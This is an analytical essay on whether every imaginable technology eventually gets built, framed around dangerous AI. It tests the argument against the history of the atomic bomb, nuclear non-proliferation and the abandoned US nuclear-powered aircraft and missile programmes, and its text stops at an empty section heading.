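# Does an imaginable technology always get built? The "genie in the bottle" argument and dangerous AI

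## What the argument claims and which steps it needs

The "genie in the bottle" argument, or genie argument for short, is the claim that once people can imagine a technological capability, someone will eventually develop it. A capability is something a technology lets its user do, whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, people push science and technology as far as they can, and danger, law and public disgust can slow them down but not stop them. The argument comes up in debates about nuclear weapons, cloning, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence. It is a form of what scholars call technological determinism, roughly the view that human choices barely alter the course of technology. If the argument is sound, campaigns to prevent a dangerous technology are mostly wasted effort, and governments would do better to prepare for its arrival. People who believe the argument have little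 reason to try to stop such a technology, which is harmful if the argument is wrong.

The image of the genie stands for two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody can un-invent a technology that already exists, because the knowledge outlasts any particular machine or ban. The second is that nobody can prevent a technology that has not been made yet, and only this claim is the genie argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes both claims within a few lines of his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," he writes, so no ball goes back. He also holds that if research continues, people will eventually draw any black ball the urn contains.

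Replies to the genie argument often miss its claim that any imaginable technology will get built. The novelist Ewan Morrison (2025) disputes a different claim, that AI cannot go back in the bottle now that it exists. He lists technologies that societies gave up, including the battery-powered taxis that appeared in London in 1897 and vanished within two years, thalidomide as a remedy for morning sickness, Concorde, and leaded petrol. These examples show that people can stop using a technology. They hardly show that it can be un-invented, since engineers still know how to make an electric taxi and London has them again. They also don't answer the genie argument, because all of these technologies were built. A few items on Morrison's list are more relevant, such as the lunar bases that people imagined and wanted after the Apollo landings but never got.

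### From an idea to a working technology

Between imagining a capability and having it lie several conditions, and a capability can fail at any of them:

1. *Imaginable.* Someone can describe the capability.
2. *Physically possible.* The laws of nature permit it.
3. *Feasible.* Known or reachable methods would achieve it at a cost some actor can pay.
4. *Pursued.* An actor who can pay decides to, and keeps at it for long enough.
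5. *Achieved.* The work succeeds.
6. *Achieved by a given date.* The work succeeds in time to vindicate a particular forecast.

A perpetual-motion machine is imaginable but physically impossible. A machine that needs the whole output of a star may be physically possible, but no one can afford to build it. The chance of clearing every step can be low even when each step is likely. For illustration, if an imagined capability has an 80% chance of clearing each of the five remaining steps, given that it cleared the one before, its chance of arriving on time is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Anyone who claims that it is nearly certain to arrive on time therefore needs every step to be nearly certain.

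The shortest version of the argument is that what can be done will be done, but "can" is ambiguous. If it means "feasible", the claim is only that somebody will try to build the technology and succeed, which is at least a serious claim about human behaviour. If it means "physically possible", the claim also implies that costs always fall far enough for somebody to pay them. If it means "imaginable", the claim is false, because people can imagine a perpetual-motion machine but can't build one. Examples of things that engineers knew how to build and then built support the claim only in the feasible sense, so they don't show that a technology that is so far only imaginable will be built.

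Bostrom's own version, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is much more careful. He first expects that if technological development continues on a broad front, people will in the long run obtain most of the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. He then offers a bolder claim, the technological completion conjecture. If scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture assumes that the technology is physically possible and gives no date. It asserts the middle steps of the chain, that anything possible and important will eventually become feasible and that someone will pursue it and succeed.

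His reason is that general progress in instruments and understanding keeps making neglected capabilities easier to develop, until "even a tiny effort" is enough or people reach the same capability by an indirect route. Funding one field rather than another therefore changes the order in which capabilities arrive, but not whether they arrive. In a note, he compares this to pouring sand into a large but finite box, where the choice of where to pour determines which piles rise first, but enough sand fills the box.

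Bostrom says the conjecture is not a tautology and names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve however long people tried, in which case the feasibility step would fail. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research in general continues, in which case the pursuit step would fail. He adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it, so the conjecture allows for a world that knows how to make a terrible weapon but has never made one.

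Retelling has broadened this claim. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a wiki entry called *Technological completion conjecture* that once followed Bostrom's wording. An editor then replaced the "important basic" capabilities with all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. A steam-powered wristwatch that nobody ever makes would be a counterexample to the wider wording but not to Bostrom's, because the capability that matters is telling the time, and people already have it.

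In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that machines or enhanced humans of greater than human intelligence would bring an abrupt break in history, which he called the Singularity. He argued that if the Singularity can happen, competition will make it happen. Even if every government understood and feared the threat, he wrote, work toward the Singularity would continue, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

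Mark Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Vinge added competition to his case in 1993, ten years after he had declared the Singularity inevitable without it. They class him as a "strong" believer, for whom the transformation is certain, and Bostrom as a "weak" one, for whom it is likely if certain conditions hold. The "strong" label seems a little unfair to Vinge, who also wrote in 1993 that maybe the Singularity "won't happen at all". He allows that the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be right to doubt machine minds, and that single neurons might compute so much that the hardware of his day fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. He is certain only that people will not hold back from something they are able to do, and his reason is competition.

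He says he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he bases this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He could not have derived it from competition, because knowing that rivals are desperate to be first tells us they will keep trying, but not how hard the problem is.

### Where the pressure comes from

The supposed pressure to build has at least three sources: curiosity, profit and rivalry. These differ in strength and in where they apply.

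Bostrom's 2019 paper imagines that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, and that the United States tries to suppress the discovery by closing university physics departments. The physicists who lose their jobs try to guess the secret. Some work it out, some of those tell colleagues to impress them, and scientists abroad discover it independently. The story is a persuasive illustration of how hard it is to keep a discovery secret, since curiosity takes few resources and is hard to police. It is persuasive about weapons too, but only because Bostrom assumes the bomb costs almost nothing to build, so knowing how to make one is almost the same as having one.

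The profit motive can take a technology further than curiosity can, because investors can pay for factories, but they abandon a technology that has no customers. London's first electric taxis were expensive, broke down often and, by Morrison's account, were slower than a horse-drawn cab, so their backers gave up for commercial reasons.

Rivalry is different because it puts pressure on people who would rather not take part. The fullest account of how this happens comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who worked on technological determinism for his doctorate. He was head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in February 2025. Historians who dislike determinism say that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replies that "military economic competition" then forces people through it. He calls the theory military–economic adaptationism, and it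 works by selection. Most groups ignore a new technology at first, but one adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. The others must then copy that group or lose resources to it. After enough rounds, the surviving societies are the ones that adopt powerful technology, whatever they originally preferred. Farming may be an example. Dafoe cites evidence that the typical person's health and welfare fell after people took it up, yet it still spread.

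A generation of sociologists and historians, the social constructivists, rejected this way of thinking. When they studied how particular machines came about, they found many dead ends, and choices shaped by people's interests and ideologies rather than by an independent technological force. The bicycle, for example, could easily have ended up looking different. They also worried that people would use talk of inevitability to excuse choices they ought to defend. Dafoe accepts their detailed findings, but objects that close study of single decisions cannot explain patterns that run across decades, such as the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He adds that people who want to steer history need to know where they will meet resistance. Both sides can be right, because the design of the bicycle may have been open even if faster transport was bound to spread.

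The more serious limit for the genie argument is that selection, as Dafoe describes it, begins once a technology has come "on the stage". It explains why a useful invention spreads, but explains much less about why anybody makes the first one. Helen Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states take up new technology faster when competition among them is fiercer, because their leaders fear attack or coercion. Their evidence has the same limit because it concerns adoption, and they observe that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. For rivalry to produce the first version of a technology, a government has to start a programme because it thinks an enemy will. That certainly happens, but it depends on what officials believe, and beliefs can be wrong or can change.

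Competition also favours only technologies that help their owners against rivals. A weapon that would kill its owner along with everyone else offers no such advantage, except perhaps as a threat. But competition does not eliminate a technology whose harm falls mostly on outsiders or arrives long after the benefit.

### One willing actor

A simpler argument does not need generations of selection. The economist David Friedman made it in the online magazine Cato Unbound in April 2018, while discussing genetic engineering of humans and human-level AI. Such technologies, he wrote, "do not have to be introduced everywhere, only somewhere". Countries differ in religion, politics and prejudices, and if at least one will accept a useful technology, even a dangerous one, that technology will probably arrive. This is the one-actor premise, that restraint (forgoing something one could have pursued and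 had reason to want) fails because a single willing and able actor is enough. Friedman adds that public resistance works best against sudden leaps. Artificial insemination, in vitro fertilisation and the choice of donors for desired traits came one after another, and such gradual change gives opponents no obvious point at which to resist.

Friedman hedges more than people who borrow his argument tend to. He requires the technology to be both possible and useful, and he says the program needed for human-level AI could come next week, next century or never. His premise is that someone will pursue the technology, and it leaves open whether the technology is feasible. He also writes mainly about whether a country would be willing to build it, but a willing country must also be able to. In Bostrom's thought experiment, anyone with a battery can make an atomic bomb. Real atomic bombs take several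 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and by Bostrom's count only nine states had such bombs in 2019.

The arithmetic behind the premise is simple. Let *n* actors each have a yearly chance *p* of achieving a capability, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them succeeds within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

An actor with a 1% chance of success each year has about a 39% chance of succeeding within 50 years. Ten such actors make 500 actor-years, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The premise feels so strong because small chances add up to near-certainty.

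The weak point is the assumption that the actors are independent. If there is a probability *q* that a common obstacle stops all of them throughout the period, the formula becomes (1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)]. With *q* at 50%, the figure for ten actors falls to about 50%.

| Actors and yearly chance, over 50 years | No common obstacle | 50% chance of a common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 actor, 1% | 39.5% | 19.7% |
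| 10 actors, 0.1% | 39.4% | 19.7% |
| 10 actors, 1% | 99.3% | 49.7% |
| 100 actors, 1% | almost 100% | 50.0% |

Going from ten actors to a hundred barely changes the right-hand column, because no number of actors can raise the probability above 1 − *q*. With that many actors, the probability depends almost entirely on whether they share an obstacle, such as an unknown law of physics, a missing material, the absence of any buyer, or a prohibition that every government able to build the technology has its own reasons to keep. The yearly chance, *p*, also matters. Ten actors at 0.1% do no better than one at 1%, and nobody knows *p* for a technology that does not exist.

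### "Not yet"

Someone who claims that a capability will arrive eventually, without giving a date, can always answer "not yet" when it fails to appear. The capability's arrival would confirm the claim, but no length of delay would refute it. This is true of Bostrom's conjecture even though he describes two ways it could be false, because observing either would require waiting out what he calls an "indefinitely prolonged" effort. The conjecture also excludes physically impossible capabilities, so a capability that turns out to be impossible does not count as a failure.

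These points make the conjecture a poor guide to any particular century, though they don't make it false, or even unreasonable as a view of the very long run. Forecasts with dates can be shown to be wrong, and Bostrom himself notes that the expected date of the Singularity had receded by roughly a year per year. The mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1965, expected it before 2000, Vinge in 1993 expected it before 2023, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2005 expected it by 2045.

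Failure can still be evidence of an obstacle, depending on how probable failure would have been without one. Suppose again that ten actors each have a 1% chance of success per year unless a common obstacle stops them all, and that the odds of such an obstacle start out even. Ten years without success raise the probability of the obstacle to about 73%, and fifty years raise it above 99%. A believer can still reply "not yet", but must now explain what the obstacle is and what will remove it. The calculation holds only if the actors were trying. If nobody tried for fifty years, the lack of success is almost no evidence of difficulty, though it may be good evidence about whether people will pursue the technology.

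The evidence that would count against the argument therefore depends on which step is in dispute. Long, well-funded failure to build a technology is evidence against its feasibility. A capability that several actors could afford and had reason to want, but that none of them pursued for decades, would count against the one-actor premise. Vinge described what he would expect to see if he were wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people had failed to automate the increasingly complex work of design, and the world would have very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". A fair test of the general claim would need predictions like these, made in advance, and a list of imagined technologies fixed before anyone knew which would arrive, because people forget most of the ones that were never built.

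## The atomic bomb: built twelve years after the idea

The atomic bomb is the best evidence for the genie argument. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, physicists later worked out how to build them, and in 1945 the United States dropped two on cities. Many of the scientists feared the weapon but built it anyway. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) treats the Second World War as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers tried to develop the bomb. Only the American programme, with British help, produced one before the war ended.

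Wells had read about radium, which gives off energy for years, and in *The World Set Free* he imagined airmen dropping bombs that go on exploding for days. He had no idea how anyone would make one. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London that year, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way it might be done. If a neutron could make an atom give off two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom, and the number of neutrons would double at every step.

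The twelve years run from Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction to the first test, and counting from that idea relies on some hindsight. Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 without knowing of any atom that would sustain one. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy told Katja Grace that Szilard planned to fire neutrons at many elements and wanted to begin with iridium, which is nowhere near uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have believed him. At that stage people could imagine the bomb but did not know whether it was physically possible. Historians remember Szilard because an atom that could sustain the reaction turned out to exist, which is a selection effect.

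The missing phenomenon was fission. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained how. Each split releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. If the average had been below one, no quantity of uranium would have exploded, regardless of how much a government wanted a bomb. Some Soviet scientists doubted that the physics would turn out so favorably. In an April 1942 letter to Stalin, quoted in Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), the physicist Georgi Flerov reported that the main argument against uranium was that success "would be too good".

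### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

By Ord's count, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before the news of fission. Once the news was out in January 1939, curiosity was enough to lead Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California to the idea within about a week. Others would soon have discovered fission without Hahn, too. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, wrote after the war that if the Germans had kept fission secret, the Americans would have found it within a few weeks.

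Szilard was afraid that Germany would use fission to build a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot-Curie to warn him that he might be asked not to publish. In March, experiments at Columbia University found that fission released about two neutrons for each one absorbed. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* recounts that Szilard concluded the world was "headed for grief". He and another Hungarian émigré, Edward Teller, wanted to withhold the results. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision. Szilard also won over colleagues in Britain and Denmark.

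Joliot-Curie refused, and his team published in *Nature* on 18 March and again on 22 April. The second paper reported enough neutrons for a chain reaction. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945, the physicist Henry Smyth thought Joliot-Curie had refused because an American journal had already printed a letter. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office began a project straight afterwards. According to *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of its study of Szilard, the French publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

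The 1939 effort to keep fission research secret was a direct test of the one-actor premise, and the result supported it. Almost everyone who mattered had agreed not to publish, but one team refused, and Fermi then saw no point in keeping quiet. However, one person can break a secrecy agreement by sending a letter to a journal, and Joliot-Curie could not have built a bomb that easily. Szilard also wanted the Allies to have the bomb before Germany did, rather than to prevent it from being built. Nobody in 1939 organised a refusal to build the bomb, so we can learn little from the episode about whether such a refusal would have lasted.

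The secrecy campaign also had some success after the French papers. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite, perhaps with impure samples, and wrongly rejected it. They had to rely on heavy water instead, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied it. Szilard also got a Princeton physicist to hold back a paper on the idea behind the plutonium bomb. MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though the delay may not have mattered because the project fell so far behind for other reasons.

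Whether physicists published their work did not always determine what other countries learned. Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in an American journal in 1940, but Ord finds no sign that the countries that needed it noticed. That same year, the Soviet physicists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb because the names of well-known physicists had stopped appearing in the journals.

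### From a calculation to an industry

Knowing that a chain reaction was possible did not make a bomb feasible. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and it is chemically identical to the rest. Engineers therefore have to separate it using a tiny difference in mass. Many scientists at first thought the factories for this would have to be impossibly large.

In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb would take about a pound of uranium-235. The historian Richard Rhodes, author of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Rhodes* that the true figure is nearer 125 pounds. Frisch and Peierls's secret memorandum persuaded the British government to investigate, and a British committee concluded that the United States or Germany could build a bomb. The underestimate gave the Allied programme some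 of its momentum. According to Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, the Germans had a more accurate estimate of the fuel needed.

The Americans moved slowly at first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted with Szilard's help, that led to a small committee on uranium. Between 1939 and 1941 the government spent about $15 million on fission research. The committee's chairman filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. In the summer of 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain to find out why nothing had happened, and he convinced Lawrence and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science. Bush took the work away from the committee. In 1942 he recommended an all-out effort, and Roosevelt approved it, apparently without consulting anyone else.

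The Manhattan Project was more an industrial undertaking than a scientific one. Ord puts American spending up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. Bush had expected $400 million. The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and about half a million in total because turnover was high. Roughly 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mostly for separating uranium, while all the theoretical and practical scientific work took 8%. This was affordable for a country at war. The project used about 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, and its total cost equalled nine days of war spending.

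The bomb project could easily have failed or finished too late. The separation plants worked poorly until engineers realised they could connect them in sequence. The plutonium bomb needed an extremely difficult design in which explosives crush the metal inwards from every side. Ord suggests that the Americans might have given up on plutonium if they had foreseen this problem early enough. In the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, they exploded a plutonium bomb in New Mexico. According to Wellerstein, they barely managed to make three bombs by that summer, and a few more months of delay might have left them with none before the war ended.

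### Pressure or war

The other wartime programmes show how far competition pushed governments that did not have America's spare money and safety from attack.

| Country | Wartime effort | Position in August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Small until 1942, then more than 125,000 people at the peak | Had made three bombs |
| Britain | Concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but not for Britain alone in wartime | Partner in the American project |
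| Germany | Secret project from April 1939; no full weapons programme after a review in early 1942 | Defeated, with no working reactor |
| Soviet Union | Official programme from 1939, set aside in 1941, about 50 people in 1943 | Had extensive secrets from spies, but no bomb |
| Japan | About 100 researchers, with too little uranium | Had no bomb |

The German case is the strongest evidence against the idea that governments always build a weapon they could build. Early in 1942 the army asked whether a major nuclear effort would help in the war. Its experts considered a bomb technically feasible but slow, risky and expensive to build, and they thought Germany would soon win anyway. Germany continued with a small reactor programme. Wellerstein regards this as a decision about resources rather than a scientific blunder. Rhodes, however, says the Germans never worked out how much material a bomb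 needed. Ord also thinks they probably overlooked the use of fast neutrons, without which a uranium bomb fizzles. Even if they were confused about the design, their decision not to spend the money could still have been sensible. But it hardly shows restraint, because officials who expected a quick victory saw little reason to want the weapon.

The Americans did not know about this decision. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States had little reliable intelligence on the German effort until late in the war and only then learned that it had foundered by mid-1942. The Manhattan Project therefore began its most expensive phase just as Germany dropped out. Rivalry did produce the first bomb, but only because the Americans wrongly believed that Germany was still competing. The project continued after Germany's defeat, with Japan as the remaining enemy. Rhodes could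 name only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, who left because the German danger had gone.

Rhodes told Patel that even without the war the bomb was "essentially inevitable", though it might have taken longer. Wellerstein calls the development of nuclear weapons during the war "an unexpected and improbable outcome". In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) he adds that without the British push the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945. Both historians could easily be right, because Rhodes is talking about whether anyone would ever have built the bomb and Wellerstein about whether anyone would have built it so soon.

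The bomb would probably have been built eventually. Every major power began reactor research before it knew that a reactor also makes plutonium, partly because reactors might be a source of energy. In peacetime, that research could have brought them much of the way to a bomb without anyone deciding to build one. Separating uranium also became far easier after the war, when small teams used existing engineering methods to perfect the centrifuge, which was about 50 times as efficient as the wartime processes. This fits Bostrom's claim that general progress makes a neglected capability easier to develop until somebody does so.

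The later bombs are weaker evidence that the technology was inevitable than they seem, because Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb could be built. Before then, a government had to risk a fortune without knowing whether any amount of money would be enough. Ord compares this to an auction in which losing bidders must also pay. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union expanded its programme, drew on what its spies had sent home, and tested a bomb in 1949. In a world at peace, the first government to build a bomb would still have had to take the risk without that proof. One probably would have, but the war explains why it happened within seven years of the discovery of fission.

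### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, later gave the genie argument its most famous line: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has paraphrased him. Oppenheimer was speaking in April 1954, at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance. He was explaining why he had opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but dropped his objections after a much better design appeared in 1951. He then said the same had been true of the atomic bomb.

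In context, Oppenheimer's remark is about how people's objections weaken once a method looks sure to work. He had experienced this himself, and his remark is evidence for one step in the genie argument, that technologies get pursued once they are feasible. It is little evidence about capabilities that nobody knows how to achieve, and Oppenheimer had resisted the hydrogen bomb while the design was poor. He was also defending his own record, so his account of his motives should be read with some caution.

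The pull of a beautiful problem does not explain the atomic bomb very well either. Physicists found the problem irresistible, which may explain why so few scientists left in 1945. But most of the money went on building and running factories, such as those at Oak Ridge, and physicists could not pay for those. Bush and Roosevelt decided to pay for them. Bush had doubted that the effort was worth the resources until the British persuaded him, and much of the remaining motive was fear of Germany.

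### Why the bomb did not spread as predicted

Most of the countries that could have copied nuclear weapons did not. Dafoe's theory of selection by competition would lead us to expect the opposite, since no weapon is more powerful and everyone knew after 1945 that they worked.

At a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said he could see a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. At the end of the 1970s there were about seven, depending on how one counts India, which had tested a device in 1974 but built no arsenal, and South Africa, which was just beginning to build one. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. Kennedy hoped to avert the danger he described, and was seeking a treaty to limit nuclear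 tests at the time. If governments acted because they shared his fear, his warning may have helped to keep the number down.

In 1963, people expected Sweden to be one of the next countries to build nuclear weapons. It had uranium, good engineers and a modern air force, and its neutrality left it without a formal ally against the Soviet Union. Its defence research institute began studying the bomb in 1945, and in 1954 the commander-in-chief publicly called for Sweden to acquire it. The plan was to get plutonium from heavy-water reactors that would also produce power. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and a strong movement among the party's women opposed the weapon. At the end of the 1950s the government postponed the decision but let research continue. The research was officially about protection against nuclear attack, but this allowed considerable work on weapon design.

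Delay helped the bomb's opponents. Bombs would have taken money from aircraft and conventional forces, so many officers lost their enthusiasm. Imported reactor fuel made the domestic reactor plan less attractive, and the American suppliers insisted on peaceful use. Defence planners also supposed that the West would probably help Sweden in a major war. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and closed down what remained of the weapons work over the next few years. This was restraint in the full sense, because Sweden could have built the bomb and many of its leaders had long wanted it. Sweden also kept most of the capability, since its engineers still knew a great deal about how to make a bomb.

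South Africa went further, completing six bombs and starting a seventh before it gave them up. It enriched its own uranium and used a gun-type design, the simpler kind dropped on Hiroshima, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium into another. Its leaders feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa and, because of apartheid, could not count on the West to defend them. They planned to reveal the weapons in a crisis to force Western governments to intervene. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end the country's isolation. He ordered the programme closed, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. In March 1993 he told parliament that the state had built the weapons and dismantled them.

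Critics have suggested that South Africa's white government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successor. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear arsenal and then given it up completely. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons, but those were Soviet weapons left on their territory in 1991.

The two cases belong to a larger pattern. Counts of the nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered range from about 31 to 38. Ten states, including South Africa, built weapons, which is between 26% and 32% of the total. The share is low partly because the counts include some states that did little more than study the question. A count of determined efforts alone would show a higher success rate. Still, most states that took an interest in nuclear weapons, the most powerful ever made, stopped without building them.

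Security guarantees explain many of these decisions. West Germany and Japan had the money and technical skill to build a bomb, but the United States had promised to defend them. When South Korea and Taiwan began secret work in the 1970s, American officials pressed both hard to stop, and the threat of losing American support was powerful. Protection removes much of the reason to copy a rival's weapon, which weakens the selection mechanism. But the United States also protected Britain and France, and they built bombs anyway, partly for status and partly because they doubted that an ally would risk its own cities for them.

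The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, reduces countries' fear that their neighbours are secretly building nuclear weapons. Members without such weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The number of programmes the treaty stopped is hard to estimate, because governments that had already lost interest were also the most willing to sign. Sweden, for example, was already giving up its programme before the treaty existed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq pursued a bomb in secret while it was a member. The treaty probably did more to keep countries like Sweden from changing their minds than to stop governments that were determined to build a bomb.

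Cost matters less than the Manhattan Project would suggest. Pakistan and North Korea were poor and got the bomb, while Canada, West Germany and Japan could have afforded it several times over. Still, a government that only half wants a bomb can be put off by what else the money could buy, a consideration that decided the matter for many Swedish officers. Centrifuges have made enrichment much cheaper, and Ord notes that uranium is too common in low-grade ore for anyone to control the supply in the long run. But making the material still takes a plant, specialised equipment and usually years of work, which gives other governments time to find out and apply pressure. If cost had been the main barrier, the number of nuclear states should have risen as the cost fell, but there has been no new one since North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006.

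## Nuclear-powered aircraft and missiles: abandoned in the 1960s, then revived

Unlike the nuclear weapons that Sweden and South Africa gave up, a nuclear-powered bomber had never been shown to work. The United States spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars trying to build one, and stopped in 1961 before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power. The Soviet Union also dropped the idea. In October 2025, Russia announced that a nuclear-powered missile had flown for 15 hours. The case therefore complicates both the view that technology can't be stopped and the view that it can.

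Nuclear propulsion was attractive because of the range it offered. Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about as much heat as burning nearly two thousand tonnes of jet fuel. A bomber with a reactor could stay in the air for days, wait far from its target and attack from an unexpected direction.

An ordinary jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel and lets it rush out of the back. In a nuclear engine, a reactor supplies the heat. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, by the MIT engineers Hecla and Kemp (2026), describes two ways of doing this. In a direct cycle, the air passes through the reactor, which keeps the engine light but makes the exhaust radioactive. In an indirect cycle, a fluid such as molten metal carries heat from the reactor to the air. The exhaust is much cleaner, but the pumps and heat exchangers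 add a lot of weight.

Weight was already the main problem, because stopping a reactor's radiation takes thick, heavy shielding. A submarine can carry that shielding, but an aircraft has to lift it, which takes more thrust and so a more powerful reactor, which then needs more shielding. Designers could save weight by shielding the crew's cabin better than the rest of the aircraft, but the ground crew would then have to service a dangerously radioactive machine. The bomber could also crash with its reactor on board.

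### Fifteen years without a flight

The American programme began in May 1946 with a study contract for the Fairchild company. According to Air Force Materiel Command, early work at Oak Ridge showed that a nuclear aircraft was feasible. The chronology *Giving Wings To The Atom* records that in September 1948 the Lexington Project, a panel run by MIT, predicted that developing one would take 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. General Electric then worked on the direct cycle and Pratt & Whitney on the indirect cycle.

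In 1955 the Air Force put a small working reactor into a converted B-36 bomber, the NB-36H. The reactor never drove the aircraft, which flew on its usual engines. The purpose was to find out how much radiation would reach the crew, according to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). The flights showed only that an aircraft could carry a running reactor. Soviet engineers made similar flights with a Tu-95 bomber in 1961. They also designed a nuclear-powered version of the bomber but never built it.

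General Electric ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but the programme never flew an aircraft on nuclear power or produced a prototype airframe. By June 1961 it had cost about $1,040 million, according to *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, a 1963 audit by the General Accounting Office, which checks spending for Congress. That is more than half the cost of the Manhattan Project, before adjusting for inflation.

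The auditors blamed much of the trouble on unstable goals. The programme alternated between research and rushing to produce a weapon, and the government cancelled the weapon version in 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactor, once waited more than two years for a Pentagon decision. The commission warned that it would be "deplorable" to develop a reactor capable of sustained flight and then discover that nobody required it. The programme spent about $17 million on buildings that were used little or not at all. Aviation Week (1963) summed up the audit by saying that constant reviews and changes of direction had doomed the project.

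President Kennedy ended the programme in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) of 28 March. He said the prospect of a "militarily useful aircraft" in the foreseeable future was "still very remote", and that the first experimental flight alone would cost at least another $1 billion. The previous administration's January budget had already proposed halving the work by dropping one of the two engines, without specifying which. Kennedy dropped both engines and the airframe, but kept the research on reactors and heat-resistant materials. According to a 1961 newspaper report quoted in LA Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011), General Electric publicly disputed both of his reasons, but its optimism is weak evidence because it was about to lose the contract.

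Kennedy's figures suggest that the project's cost was fairly close to the $2 billion that the Lexington panel had predicted in 1948. The government had already spent about a billion dollars and needed at least another billion for a first flight. The panel was still too optimistic, because an experimental flight is much less than a usable bomber. But the government gave up thirteen years into a forecast of 15 to 20 years because it no longer thought finishing the project was worth the money.

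### Project Pluto

A missile has no crew, so it needs much less shielding than an aircraft. In 1957 the United States began work on a nuclear-powered cruise missile under the name Project Pluto. Its engine was a ramjet, which has no compressor and relies on the missile's speed to force air through the reactor. The missile was meant to fly at treetop height at three and a half times the speed of sound and drop nuclear weapons on a series of targets.

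Pluto's engine worked in ground tests. In 1964, engineers in Nevada ran the full-size reactor on a railway car for five minutes at 513 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 pounds of thrust. The government cancelled Pluto the same year. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *a possible design for burevestnik* (2026) dismisses the design with "It didn't work", which is unfair given the ground tests. But no Pluto missile flew, so nobody learned whether the reactor would survive hours of rain, birds and rough air, or whether the missile could navigate at low altitude.

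### A better way to do the same job

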